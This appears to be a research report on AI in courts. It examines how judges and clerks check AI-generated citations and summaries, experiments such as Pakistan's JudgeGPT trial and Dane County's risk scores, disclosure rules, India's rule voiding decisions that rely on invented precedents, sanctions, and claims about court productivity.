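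As summarised by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), interim guidance for the American federal courts has no such exceptions and recommends that users review and independently verify all AI-generated content. The post suggests that judges who leave much of their work to law clerks probably won't do this. Both sets of rules also assume that people who do check will usually find the errors, which is an empirical claim.

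### Four kinds of error

A reviewer's chance of finding an error depends largely on which documents she has to open to see it. The times below are rough estimates for someone with a good legal database.

| Error | Check that reveals it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation | One or two minutes |
| Real case, invented passage | Open the judgment and search for the words | Two to five minutes |
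| Correct quotation that doesn't support the point | Read the passage in context, and sometimes the whole judgment | Ten minutes to an hour or more |
| Omission from a summary | Read the file that the summary replaced | About 15 hours for 900 pages, at a minute a page |

The Mumbai order contained the two kinds of error that are easiest to catch, and they still got past an appellate tribunal. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, most of which a database search would have exposed. But failing to find a case doesn't prove it was invented, because free American databases don't hold every judgment.

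An invented passage can fool a well-informed reader more easily than an uninformed one. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives the example of a court filing that quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real American case about preserving evidence, as saying that a lawyer's duty to supervise is "nondelegable". The citation was accurate and the idea resembles principles discussed in that litigation, but the words do not appear in the judgment. A lawyer who remembered the case would probably have accepted the quotation without checking it.

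A word search will not catch a quotation that is real but irrelevant. To catch it, the reviewer has to understand what the judge was deciding, and competent people may disagree. In Verma's study, three legal analysts read citations alongside the cited text and labelled each as supporting the point or not. Their labels matched the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time on average, and some mismatches may be due to errors in the expected answers.

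Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because checking every sentence of the summary doesn't reveal them, as with the missing letter in the 900-page file. The only full check is to read the whole file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

The largest experiment on judges and language models took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. When a judge asks a question, the program retrieves the ten best-matching passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

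The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, including warnings about invented citations and practice in checking sources. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The third, of 182, took only the general course. Judges in the first group submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 in the second.

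The results on quality are encouraging. Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. A language model compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one higher in about 59% of comparisons for the treatment group and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers also compared judgments without knowing which was which, and their choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's.

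None of this measures whether the judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Parties appeal when they suspect an error, and they have no reason to suspect an invented ruling if nobody looks it up. The Pakistani data also cover only appeals within the trial courts, and it may take years before reversals by higher courts show how sound the judgments were. The comparison of judgments favors clear writing and good legal reasoning, which a paragraph can have even if it relies on a false precedent.

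The judges' chat records give some indirect evidence. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they told the program to write or edit something whose content they had already settled. In the rest, they asked it to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them, and checking matters most for these requests. The specific training moved judges towards summarising and improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are more likely. That reduces the number of errors judges encounter, which may be easier than teaching them to spot errors. But summaries can leave things out, and a database search wouldn't expose an omission as it would an invented answer.

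Mehmood and colleagues could have tested whether judges catch errors by giving each group a few answers with known faults and counting how many the judges accepted. Nobody seems to have published such a test with serving judges and a language model. Yet in a survey of 112 American federal judges, more than 60% said they had tried at least one of several popular AI tools for court work (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

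### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Psychologists studied it in other kinds of automation long before chatbots existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that it leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a judge adopts a false precedent. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a judge misses a late filing because the summary left out the date.

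A systematic review of medical decision aids found that how advice is presented and how hard it is to verify both affect how often people follow bad advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that people also skip independent checks more when they have a lot on their minds, and that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. A busy court that gives its judges well-written AI drafts therefore has most of the conditions for automation bias.

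A judge who checks only the answers that sound doubtful will miss errors an AI states confidently. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles but struggled with recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. At worst, 31.7% of their answers were wrong despite high confidence.

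Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025, the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% to 1.23% in 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At the lowest rate, a clerk would check about 80 correct citations for every false one. She might reasonably decide after the first 50 that the program was reliable and stop checking. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, so she would have more to check and would recognise fewer from memory.

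Anchoring, the pull of an initial figure or proposal on later judgments, can distort a judge's view even when an AI draft contains no false statement. Thomson Reuters notes a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges which found that anchoring influenced their decisions. Sierra Liu cites an experiment in which the roll of rigged dice affected sentences. A draft that proposes three years and gives reasons could probably affect them too. Martin (2026), in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*, calls an AI draft the most seductive anchor imaginable because it looks like a lawyer's own work. That is a commentator's argument, and the experiments he draws on did not involve AI drafts.

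People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, often because of earlier false alarms. A clerk whose citation checker has wrongly flagged ten real cases may dismiss a correct eleventh warning. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore a poor remedy. Their trust in the program needs to roughly match its record on that task, and few courts could tell them what that record is.

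### Risk scores in Dane County

Before language models, researchers had studied how judges respond to risk scores. The most careful field study ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judicial officers called commissioners decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go free on a promise to return. The county wanted to introduce the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age, current charge and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and it also produced a recommendation on bail. In a randomly chosen half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the scores and the recommendation.

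*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scores changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 58% without cash bail when they had no score and 45% when they had one. But 28% of people in the group with scores faced a new criminal allegation or committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

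Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 of the cases to ask whether the scores made decisions more accurate. This is difficult to measure, because if a commissioner sets bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. The researchers solved the problem by comparing the two groups. Let *N* be the share of people who would miss court if released without bail. Let *F* be the share whom commissioners release without bail and who then miss court, and *B* the share who get bail. The commissioners' mistakes are the people in *F*, plus those who got bail but would have turned up anyway, who make up *B* − (*N* − *F*). The total error rate is therefore

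2*F* + *B* − *N*.

Nobody can observe *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

Seeing the recommendations made almost no difference to the accuracy of the commissioners' decisions. They agreed with the program in about 76% of cases when they saw its recommendations and 70% when they did not. They rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail, but were not reliably right when they did so. Following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the commissioners made, mainly by imposing bail on people who would have behaved if released. A language model also performed worse than the commissioners, but that test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

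Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County. They also estimate that bail could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, so even excellent advice might not have reduced crime. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, found that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

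The trial gives reason to worry about human review, mainly of advice that nobody can check at the time of the decision, such as how long a sentence should be or which witness to believe. Being able to reject such advice seems to do little good unless the judge can tell which recommendations are bad. The trial doesn't show that judges would miss a false citation, because they can look up a precedent, and a commissioner has no such way to check whether someone will come back to court.

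### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who warned of a "false sense of security", surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies let an agency use a flawed or controversial tool as long as a person reviews its output. If people can't review it well, the requirement protects nobody, but the agency can still use the tool. The policy then makes the tool look acceptable without correcting it, and the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

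Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts the tool. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The evidence from Dane County supports part of this argument. The commissioners had full authority to overrule the program and often did, but they couldn't reliably identify its mistakes. They still did better than the program would have done alone, so removing them would have meant more unnecessary bail. Human review can be worth having even when it is much weaker than a policy assumes. But it can't turn a bad tool into a good one, and a court that approves a poor summariser because judges will check the summaries is making the mistake Green describes.

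India's draft is open to his objection because the assessment a committee receives before approving a tool must explain how a human stays involved, but not whether that human finds errors. A High Court could test this by giving 20 clerks summaries of closed files, with a known document left out of some summaries. It would have a first estimate within weeks, so requiring such figures need not stop adoption, even if no court has them now.

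### Making review work better

Most other replies to Green accept that ordinary review is weak and try to strengthen it. The best-supported proposal is to have people decide before they see the program's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, though the participants were not judges deciding cases. In areas of law he knows well, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, decides first and then has AI draft the ruling, Minnesota Lawyer reports. The method suits recommendations and drafts but can't help with summaries, because a judge would have to read the file to decide what its summary should include.

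Asking the program for an explanation is less likely to help. Explanations can make people rely on the program even more, because a plausible reason persuades them whether or not it is true. Explanations help when checking them is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reader can quickly check a footnote that opens the cited paragraph, but not a page of fluent reasoning about why a witness is unreliable.

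Automatic citation checking has been tested most directly. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs, added some that models had produced on their own, and had five models look for the errors using legal databases and the web. GPT-5 did best, finding 84% of them. It reliably detected invented cases and caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed rulings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers. It also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made. However, judging by its reported scores, only about two in five of its warnings were correct.

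Verma gave the models the text of the cited page, which removed the problem of access. The models caught at least 93% of citations to the wrong case. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, the models caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions, because they tended to accept any page on the same general topic. Telling them to check the page itself helped but also produced more false alarms.

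Suppose a draft judgment has 100 citations and five of them point to a page that doesn't support the claim. At the rates Verma reports for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, the checker would catch three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 good ones. A clerk can look through 15 warnings in an afternoon, but she could miss the other two bad citations because she now has a reason not to open the 85 that the checker passed. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may do better, but a court should measure that before it lets staff skip the unflagged citations. Automatic checks for invented cases already seem good enough to run on every filing and draft judgment, with a person looking up whatever the program can't find.

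Planted errors would test the reviewers rather than the software. Airports already test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A court could insert a false ruling into one research note in 50 and reveal it before anyone relied on it. No court seems to have tried this, but one survey suggests it might make reviewers check more often. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. These were self-reports, and careful students may simply find more fabrications. If coming across a fabrication does make people more careful, a planted error could have the same effect without harming a litigant. The court would need to run such tests on closed files or keep a strict record of every planted error, because a forgotten one could end up in a real judgment.

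A second reader helps only if she goes back to the sources. The appellate tribunal in the Mumbai case was a second reader but trusted the first. The opposing party is usually better placed to catch a false citation because she benefits if it is false. Counsel for the suspended director exposed the six rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy therefore advises litigants to check any adverse decision for hallucinations. That is good advice for people with lawyers, but someone representing herself may not have access to the necessary database. None of the studies here compared one reader with two.

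Limits on the number of cases per reviewer are also untested in courts, although the finding that people check less when they are overloaded supports them. The judges in the Pakistani trial decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes per case. A judge could look up a few citations in that time, but reading two or three of the rulings in context would take all of it. A useful limit would also have to count pages, because checking ten 900-page files for omissions takes about 150 hours, nearly a full working month. Few courts could do that for every summary, but they could have someone read one file in ten in full and compare it with its summary. Judges could then at least estimate how much the other nine summaries were missing.

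## Undisclosed use and the consequences of breaking the rules

A judge can compare an AI summary with the file only if she knows that a program wrote the summary. If her clerk made it with a chatbot and didn't mention it, she will read it as the clerk's own work. Approval, testing and audits have the same limit. Even if a court's rules cover every use of AI, the court can enforce them only on use it knows about, and it won't know about a chatbot on a clerk's phone unless somebody tells it.

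### What judges know about their own staff

The most detailed recent figures come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% used one every week. The most common use was legal research, for which about 30% of the respondents used AI and about 40% said other people in their chambers did.

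Only 39% of the judges surveyed said court administrators had offered them training, and about three-quarters of those had attended. A third permitted their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged but did not prohibit it, and 24% had no official policy. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the federal courts' administrative office had issued its first interim guidance on AI five months earlier but declined to share it.

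Several judges wrote that they did not know whether or how their staff used AI. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to exaggerate it. The judges' answers about themselves are also somewhat inconsistent. About 38% said they had never used any of the listed tools, but 51% said they didn't use AI in their work when asked what they used it for, so about a dozen judges seem to have reported using an AI tool and then said they did not use AI. Some may have tried a tool once and forgotten it, and others may not think of the AI in their legal database as AI.

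Nearly four in five of the judges did not reply to the survey, and any who wanted to hide their use of AI had a reason not to. Surveys, like disclosure rules, depend on people willingly reporting their own use.

### Errors that began inside the court

A trial court in Andhra Pradesh, India, cited four invented judgments in a ruling about a report by an Advocate Commissioner, a lawyer whom a court appoints for tasks such as inspecting a property. The state's High Court upheld the ruling in January 2026. According to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*, the High Court reasoned that the trial court had applied settled principles and that the parties could still challenge the report at trial.

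The defendants went to the Supreme Court, where Justices Narasimha and Aradhe heard the case. In their order of 27 February, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another* (2026), the judges wrote that they were concerned about how the case had been decided rather than the result. SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents* reports that they considered a decision based on fake judgments "not an error in the decision making" but possible misconduct. They told the trial court not to rely on the commissioner's report for the time being, appointed a senior lawyer to assist them, and asked the government's chief lawyers and the Bar Council of India to respond. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* notes that by 26 March the Supreme Court was describing invented judgments as a problem of epidemic proportions.

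Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case contained invented quotations and misreported outcomes. Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law on diversity programmes misquoted the law and named people who were not parties. The judges later explained in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern of Neals's had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both drafts had gone out before anyone completed the usual checks.

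Neals already prohibited such use in his chambers, but only by word of mouth, and the intern broke the rule without telling him. He has since put it in writing, which will help with interns who did not know the rule but not with those who ignore it. Three judges discussed the alternatives on a panel in November 2026, and Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, concluded from the discussion that practical guardrails work better than blanket bans. Pemberton was writing for Everlaw, which sells AI software to lawyers, but the Neals case supports the point, because an intern who may use an approved tool and has to log it has less reason to hide what he did.

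### Filings from outside, and AI that nobody chose

AI also reaches judges through the documents that lawyers and litigants file. Stanford researchers examined complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, in four American state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of these complaints showing signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026). Both figures exclude debt collection cases.

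These are estimates, because AI is difficult to detect in legal writing. Lawyers already use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases, which leaves a detector with fewer clues. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved AI, and on filings from before ChatGPT.

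The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes how another team ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,600 federal complaints. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so it rarely mistakes human writing for AI text. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The true share is probably higher, since the Stanford team found that Pangram missed AI text in court filings or needed extensive tuning to find it.

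Detection may improve. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the most capable models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. But many filings mix human and AI writing, because a lawyer rewrites half of a generated draft. Detectors also examine only the wording, so they can't catch a judge who asks a chatbot which side should win and then writes the reasons herself.

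Office software causes a different problem, because people may use AI without deciding to. Search engines put a generated answer above the results, and word processors offer to finish a sentence. Some judges in the American survey said those search answers were the only AI they used outside work. Others said they formally prohibited AI but let clerks use the AI research tools in Westlaw, a legal database. One judge described a ban on generative AI, "depending on how you define that term".

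India's draft covers ordinary software that contains AI, which, read literally, includes a grammar checker that a lawyer leaves switched on. A definition that covered only chatbots would miss a research database that writes case summaries. A court could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what the software does, whatever the product is called. The rules would then apply to a program that wrote, summarised or translated something a judge will rely on, but not to one that only corrected the spelling.

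### Who has to disclose what

Regulation 43 of the Supreme Court of India's draft requires parties, lawyers and courts to disclose their use of AI. A party or lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare any document must file a signed declaration with it, and the judge may ask which system they used, how much it did and how they checked the output. Courts must tell the parties when AI materially assists with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that may affect their case. Courts must also declare, on a separate form, any use of AI that they initiate. The published draft includes neither form, so people commenting on it couldn't tell how long a declaration would be.

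A stricter duty is easy to miss because it appears among the definitions. Nobody may file content from generative AI unless they disclose its origin and a "designated centralised mechanism" verifies it. Regulation 44 creates an AI Content Verification Authority to maintain the standards and tools for this. If the authority had to approve every AI-assisted document before filing, a tenant who needed an urgent order might wait longer for that approval than for the judge.

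England and Wales take nearly the opposite approach. Under the judiciary's guidance to judges, lawyers who use AI responsibly generally need not mention it, although a judge may ask them to confirm that they have checked their citations. Judges also generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

The usual objection to disclosure rules is that they burden honest people and miss everyone else. A careful lawyer who used AI to shorten her argument files the declaration, and her opponent mocks it at the hearing, while a careless lawyer who pastes in three invented cases declares nothing. If most self-represented litigants in a court use AI, the judge also learns very little from a declaration about which documents to check. One judge in the American survey said of his own approach, "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct".

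This is a strong objection to making lawyers declare that they used AI, but not to making them certify that every authority exists and that they have read it, because that duty applies however they prepared the filing. Marc Treadwell, a federal judge in Georgia, requires self-represented plaintiffs to do both, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. A false certificate also makes sanctions easier, since a judge need only show that the case doesn't exist. An electronic filing system could look up each citation automatically, which would catch invented ones even when nobody had declared using AI.

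The case for disclosure is much stronger for courts than for lawyers. A lawyer's opponent can read her filing and look up its citations, but a party can't see what a judge read before deciding. If the judge relied on an AI summary of a 900-page file and the summary left out an important letter, the parties are the people most likely to notice, but only if they know the summary exists and can read it. The court could disclose the summary and withhold the judge's questions to the program, since revealing those questions would come close to exposing her deliberations.

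A party may have a remedy under the draft if a court doesn't disclose that it used AI. Regulation 20 bans any "undisclosed" AI system in a process that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty, and a party harmed by a banned use can apply to the court where it happened. But she has to find out about the use first, and it is unclear whether a program counts as undisclosed if the court lists it in its AI register but doesn't tell the parties that it used the program in their case.

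### When one invented citation voids a decision

In the July judgment, the Supreme Court of India declared that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Judges must set it aside if even "an iota" of such material enters the process, whether or not it affected the result.

Appeal courts normally ask whether an error mattered. Section 99 of India's Code of Civil Procedure bars appeal courts there from reversing a decree because of an irregularity that affects neither the merits nor the court's jurisdiction, and American courts follow a similar rule on "harmless error". The Andhra Pradesh High Court reasoned this way when it upheld the trial court's ruling despite the four invented judgments.

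Suppose a lender sues a shopkeeper for 300,000 rupees. The shopkeeper says he repaid the money in cash and produces a receipt. The judge hears four witnesses, finds that the receipt is forged and rules for the lender. Early in her judgment, she mentions that the lender sued within the three years the law allows. The shopkeeper has never disputed this, and the statute is clear, but she cites a precedent for it that a research tool invented.

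Under the ordinary approach, the appeal court deletes the citation and the judgment stands, because the statute supports the point without it. Under the July rule, the judgment is void. If the judge is available, she might issue a corrected version within days. If she has retired, her successor may want to hear the witnesses again, and one of them may have died. The lender did nothing wrong but has to wait, perhaps for years, while a man whom a court found to have relied on a forged receipt gets another chance.

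The July rule still has advantages. Appeal judges don't have to guess what a colleague would have decided without the false citation, which is hard to do honestly when they already agree with the result. The rule also gives every losing party a reason to check the citations in a judgment, as the losing side did in the Mumbai case.

As a deterrent, however, the July rule penalises the wrong people. The judge who failed to check loses some time and reputation, but the winning party loses the judgment. The rule may also discourage judges from admitting mistakes. Under the ordinary approach, a judge who finds an invented citation in her own published judgment can correct it quietly, but under the July rule, admitting it invalidates the decision. The rule also does not cover a judge who lets a program write her whole judgment, as long as any cases it cites are real.

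A litigant could exploit the rule. Suppose the shopkeeper's lawyer, expecting to lose, slips an invented case into his argument, and the judge discusses it before ruling for the lender. Read literally, the rule lets the shopkeeper have the ruling set aside because fake material entered the decision-making process. The Supreme Court would surely refuse to let him benefit from his own lawyer's fabrication, but its judgment contains no such exception.

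It sets no time limit either. Programs can already find invented cases quickly, so somebody could run one over every Indian judgment since chatbots became popular and list the decisions that are supposedly void. People may have sold land or remarried relying on some of them. The judges ordered the parties in the Mumbai case to keep things as they were until the new hearing, but they did not explain what happens to steps others have already taken under a void order.

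A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. An appeal court could set aside any decision that uses an invented authority to support a disputed point, unless the judge also cited real authority that clearly supports that point. The losing party would not have to prove that the result would have been different.

| Question for the appeal court | The shopkeeper's case | The Mumbai order |
|---|---|---|
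| Did any invented precedent enter the decision? (July rule) | Void | Void |
| Did the error affect the result? (ordinary approach) | Stands | Uncertain without deciding the loan dispute |
| Did it support a disputed point that lacked clear real authority? (narrower rule) | Stands, with a correction | Set aside |

As a safeguard, the narrower rule should require the appeal court to look up every authority in the judgment before it lets the result stand. An invented citation on a trivial point can be a sign that nobody checked the citations on important points.

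### Penalties for lawyers and litigants

Lawyers can lose money, clients and eventually their licence. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 an American federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, because three of his filings contained false citations or misdescribed rulings. Pinsent Masons, the law firm whose associate accepted an invented passage of a statute, worsened its position by sending the English court a misleading explanation that the software had helped to write. The Supreme Court of India recounts that the judge did not begin contempt proceedings because he found no deliberate dishonesty. But he criticised the firm publicly, its clients had to move to other lawyers, and it reported itself to its regulator.

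Invented cases keep appearing despite penalties like these. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that in October 2026, three months after the July judgment, the Supreme Court of India found apparently nonexistent judgments in a compilation that one side had filed. The incident suggests that some lawyers either had not heard of the July judgment or did not realise that they were breaking it, and a heavier penalty changes little for someone who believes the citations are real. A single incident doesn't show, however, that the judgment had no effect.

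Professional discipline also doesn't apply to most of the people responsible, because they aren't lawyers and have no licence to lose. The researcher Damien Charlotin has recorded more than 1,400 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, and three in five came from people without lawyers, according to DK Law. Bloomberg Law counted at least 24 such people whom American courts had fined since mid-2023. This suggests that fines are rare, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same cases.

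*The New Pro Se* (2026) found that American judges were more likely to dismiss complaints with signs of AI drafting, and that these cases ended earlier. This may be because people with weak cases can't find a lawyer and turn to AI instead. For someone who honestly believed a chatbot, a warning and a chance to correct the filing seem fairer than a fine, at least the first time. A free citation checker on the court's website would probably prevent more errors than warnings or fines.

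### Penalties for judges

LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* reports that in February, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe said the Andhra Pradesh trial court's reliance on fake judgments "would be a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow". By July they were using "misconduct" only for advocates and called the same conduct by a judge a "serious lapse". They told the Bar Council to set penalties for lawyers but gave no similar instruction to the bodies that discipline judges.

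A government that could punish judges for technical errors might use that power against those whose rulings it disliked. This risk is a reason to let other judges run the disciplinary process, as India's High Courts already do for the trial judges below them. A sensible scale would respond to one unchecked citation with training and to repeated ones with formal discipline, and would treat concealment as more serious than either.

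Suing the judge is unlikely to work, at least in the United States. Judges there generally can't be sued for their rulings, even malicious ones. The exceptions are nonjudicial acts and acts entirely outside the judge's jurisdiction. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family case, claimed that Judge Mari Parlade had relied wholly on AI to rule on his motions. He argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" could not be a judicial act (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*).

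On 12 August 2026 a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the suit. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that American courts ask four questions to decide whether an act is judicial: whether judges normally do it, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a case before that judge and whether the judge was acting in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case plainly qualifies. The test depends on the kind of act, not on how much thought went into it, so Navarro did not have to find out whether Parlade had used AI or decide whether the law would have allowed it.

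The result is less alarming than it sounds, because if an allegation of AI use were enough to remove immunity, any losing party could make one, and judges would spend their time defending how they researched their rulings. Immunity from lawsuits also doesn't protect the ruling from an appeal or the judge from discipline. But both require evidence of what happened in chambers, and a litigant in Phillips's position can't get it unless the court kept a record of its AI use and someone can order the court to produce it.

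## What control costs in speed, and what it saves

Checking citations, keeping records and telling the parties about AI all take time, and India's courts have very little to spare. They had 56.4 million unresolved cases in July 2026, according to the law minister's figures (Telangana Today, *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts*, 2026), up from the 53.1 million that the Ministry of Law and Justice (2025) reported to Parliament a year earlier. Nearly all the increase was in the district and subordinate courts, where the backlog reached 49.9 million (Kashmir Life, *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases*, 2026).

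The Delhi High Court received 7,672 cases in July 2026 and its judges finished 6,264, according to the court's *Institution, Disposal and Pendency of Cases During the Month of July, 2026* (2026). The judges would have had to finish 22% more to stop the backlog growing. The Supreme Court's backlog also grew that month, by 1,404 cases, according to Supreme Court Observer's *July 2026* (2026).

More than 80,000 cases in the High Courts are over 30 years old, and Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026) reports a similar number in the district courts. A delay of that length is an injustice even if the court decides correctly. Someone who wins back her land after 30 years has lost 30 years' use of it. Over 400,000 people in India are in jail awaiting trial, according to the DRK Foundation, which funds court software, and those the courts acquit can't get the time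 back. Delay also makes decisions less accurate, because witnesses forget or die. And it favours whoever holds the money, since a creditor who needs the money soon may settle for half of what is owed.

### Where the time goes

| Stage | What takes the time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a summons | Finding the defendant and delivering the papers | Preparing the papers, but not delivering them |
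| Listing | Defective filings, and more cases on the list than a judge can hear | Spotting defects and estimating the length of hearings |
| Adjournments | Absent lawyers, witnesses and police officers | Very little, apart from sending reminders and avoiding clashes of dates |
| Recording evidence | Dictation, handwriting and corrections | Most of the typing |
| Writing judgments | Reading the file, research and drafting | Research and drafting, but less of the reading |

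The law minister attributed the backlog to complicated facts, the nature of the evidence, and how well lawyers, investigators, witnesses and litigants cooperate. AI can do little about most of these. A program can remind a police officer to come to court, but the hearing still fails if the officer doesn't appear.

Recording evidence looks more promising. India has too few skilled stenographers, and in some rural courts the judges do the typing themselves, according to a Stanford Social Innovation Review profile of the founder of Adalat AI. Kerala's courts must use Adalat AI's transcription program. ThePrint reports that dictating to a typist also meant several rounds of corrections.

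Saving an hour of work doesn't necessarily shorten a case. A lawsuit that lasts five years may need only 20 hours of a judge's time, and the parties spend the rest of those years waiting for the next hearing. If transcription saves two of the judge's hours, cases end sooner only if the court uses the time to hold more hearings.

### What the trials measured

No one seems to have published results from a controlled evaluation of transcription or translation in Indian courts. Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), an account of a talk about the program, credits it with making judges two to three times as productive in randomised trials, but this is the supplier's claim. *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a preliminary pilot in 80 courtrooms in Odisha and a state-wide trial still to come, but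 gives no results for either.

The claim is also doubtful if "productive" means finishing cases. A judge who spends 40% of her time recording evidence would finish at most 67% more cases if that work disappeared. To finish twice as many, she would have to save half her working time. The program may well double typing speed, which is useful but a much smaller gain.

The evidence on India's other tools is no better. Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government account, credits AI with making transcription, translation, research and the checking of filings more efficient, but gives no measured time savings. Translating a finished judgment helps people read it but can't have shortened the case. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab's *AI for Justice* (2026), which draws on interviews with judges, court staff and suppliers, found that many pilots had no clear objectives,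 timelines or measures of success. The government has set aside about 536 million rupees for AI, blockchain and similar technology in the High Courts, and a small part of that would pay for proper trials of these tools.

There is better evidence from Brazil, though for a much more modest tool. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) reports a test of a system called MIDAS in Fortaleza in mid-2025. After a judge rules, a clerk prepares the document that puts the ruling into effect, such as a summons letter. MIDAS groups rulings with similar wording so that a clerk can prepare, say, ten summonses in one batch.

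The trial compared 37 clerks who had access to MIDAS with 25 who worked in the usual way. The clerks with MIDAS produced about ten more documents a day, an increase of 37%, and the average time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. A script randomly chose which rulings went to the clerks without MIDAS, so both groups had comparable work. But the clerks themselves were not randomly assigned, and the faster ones may have ended up in the MIDAS group. Also, 22 of the 37 used MIDAS for only part of their work, which would make the effect look smaller.

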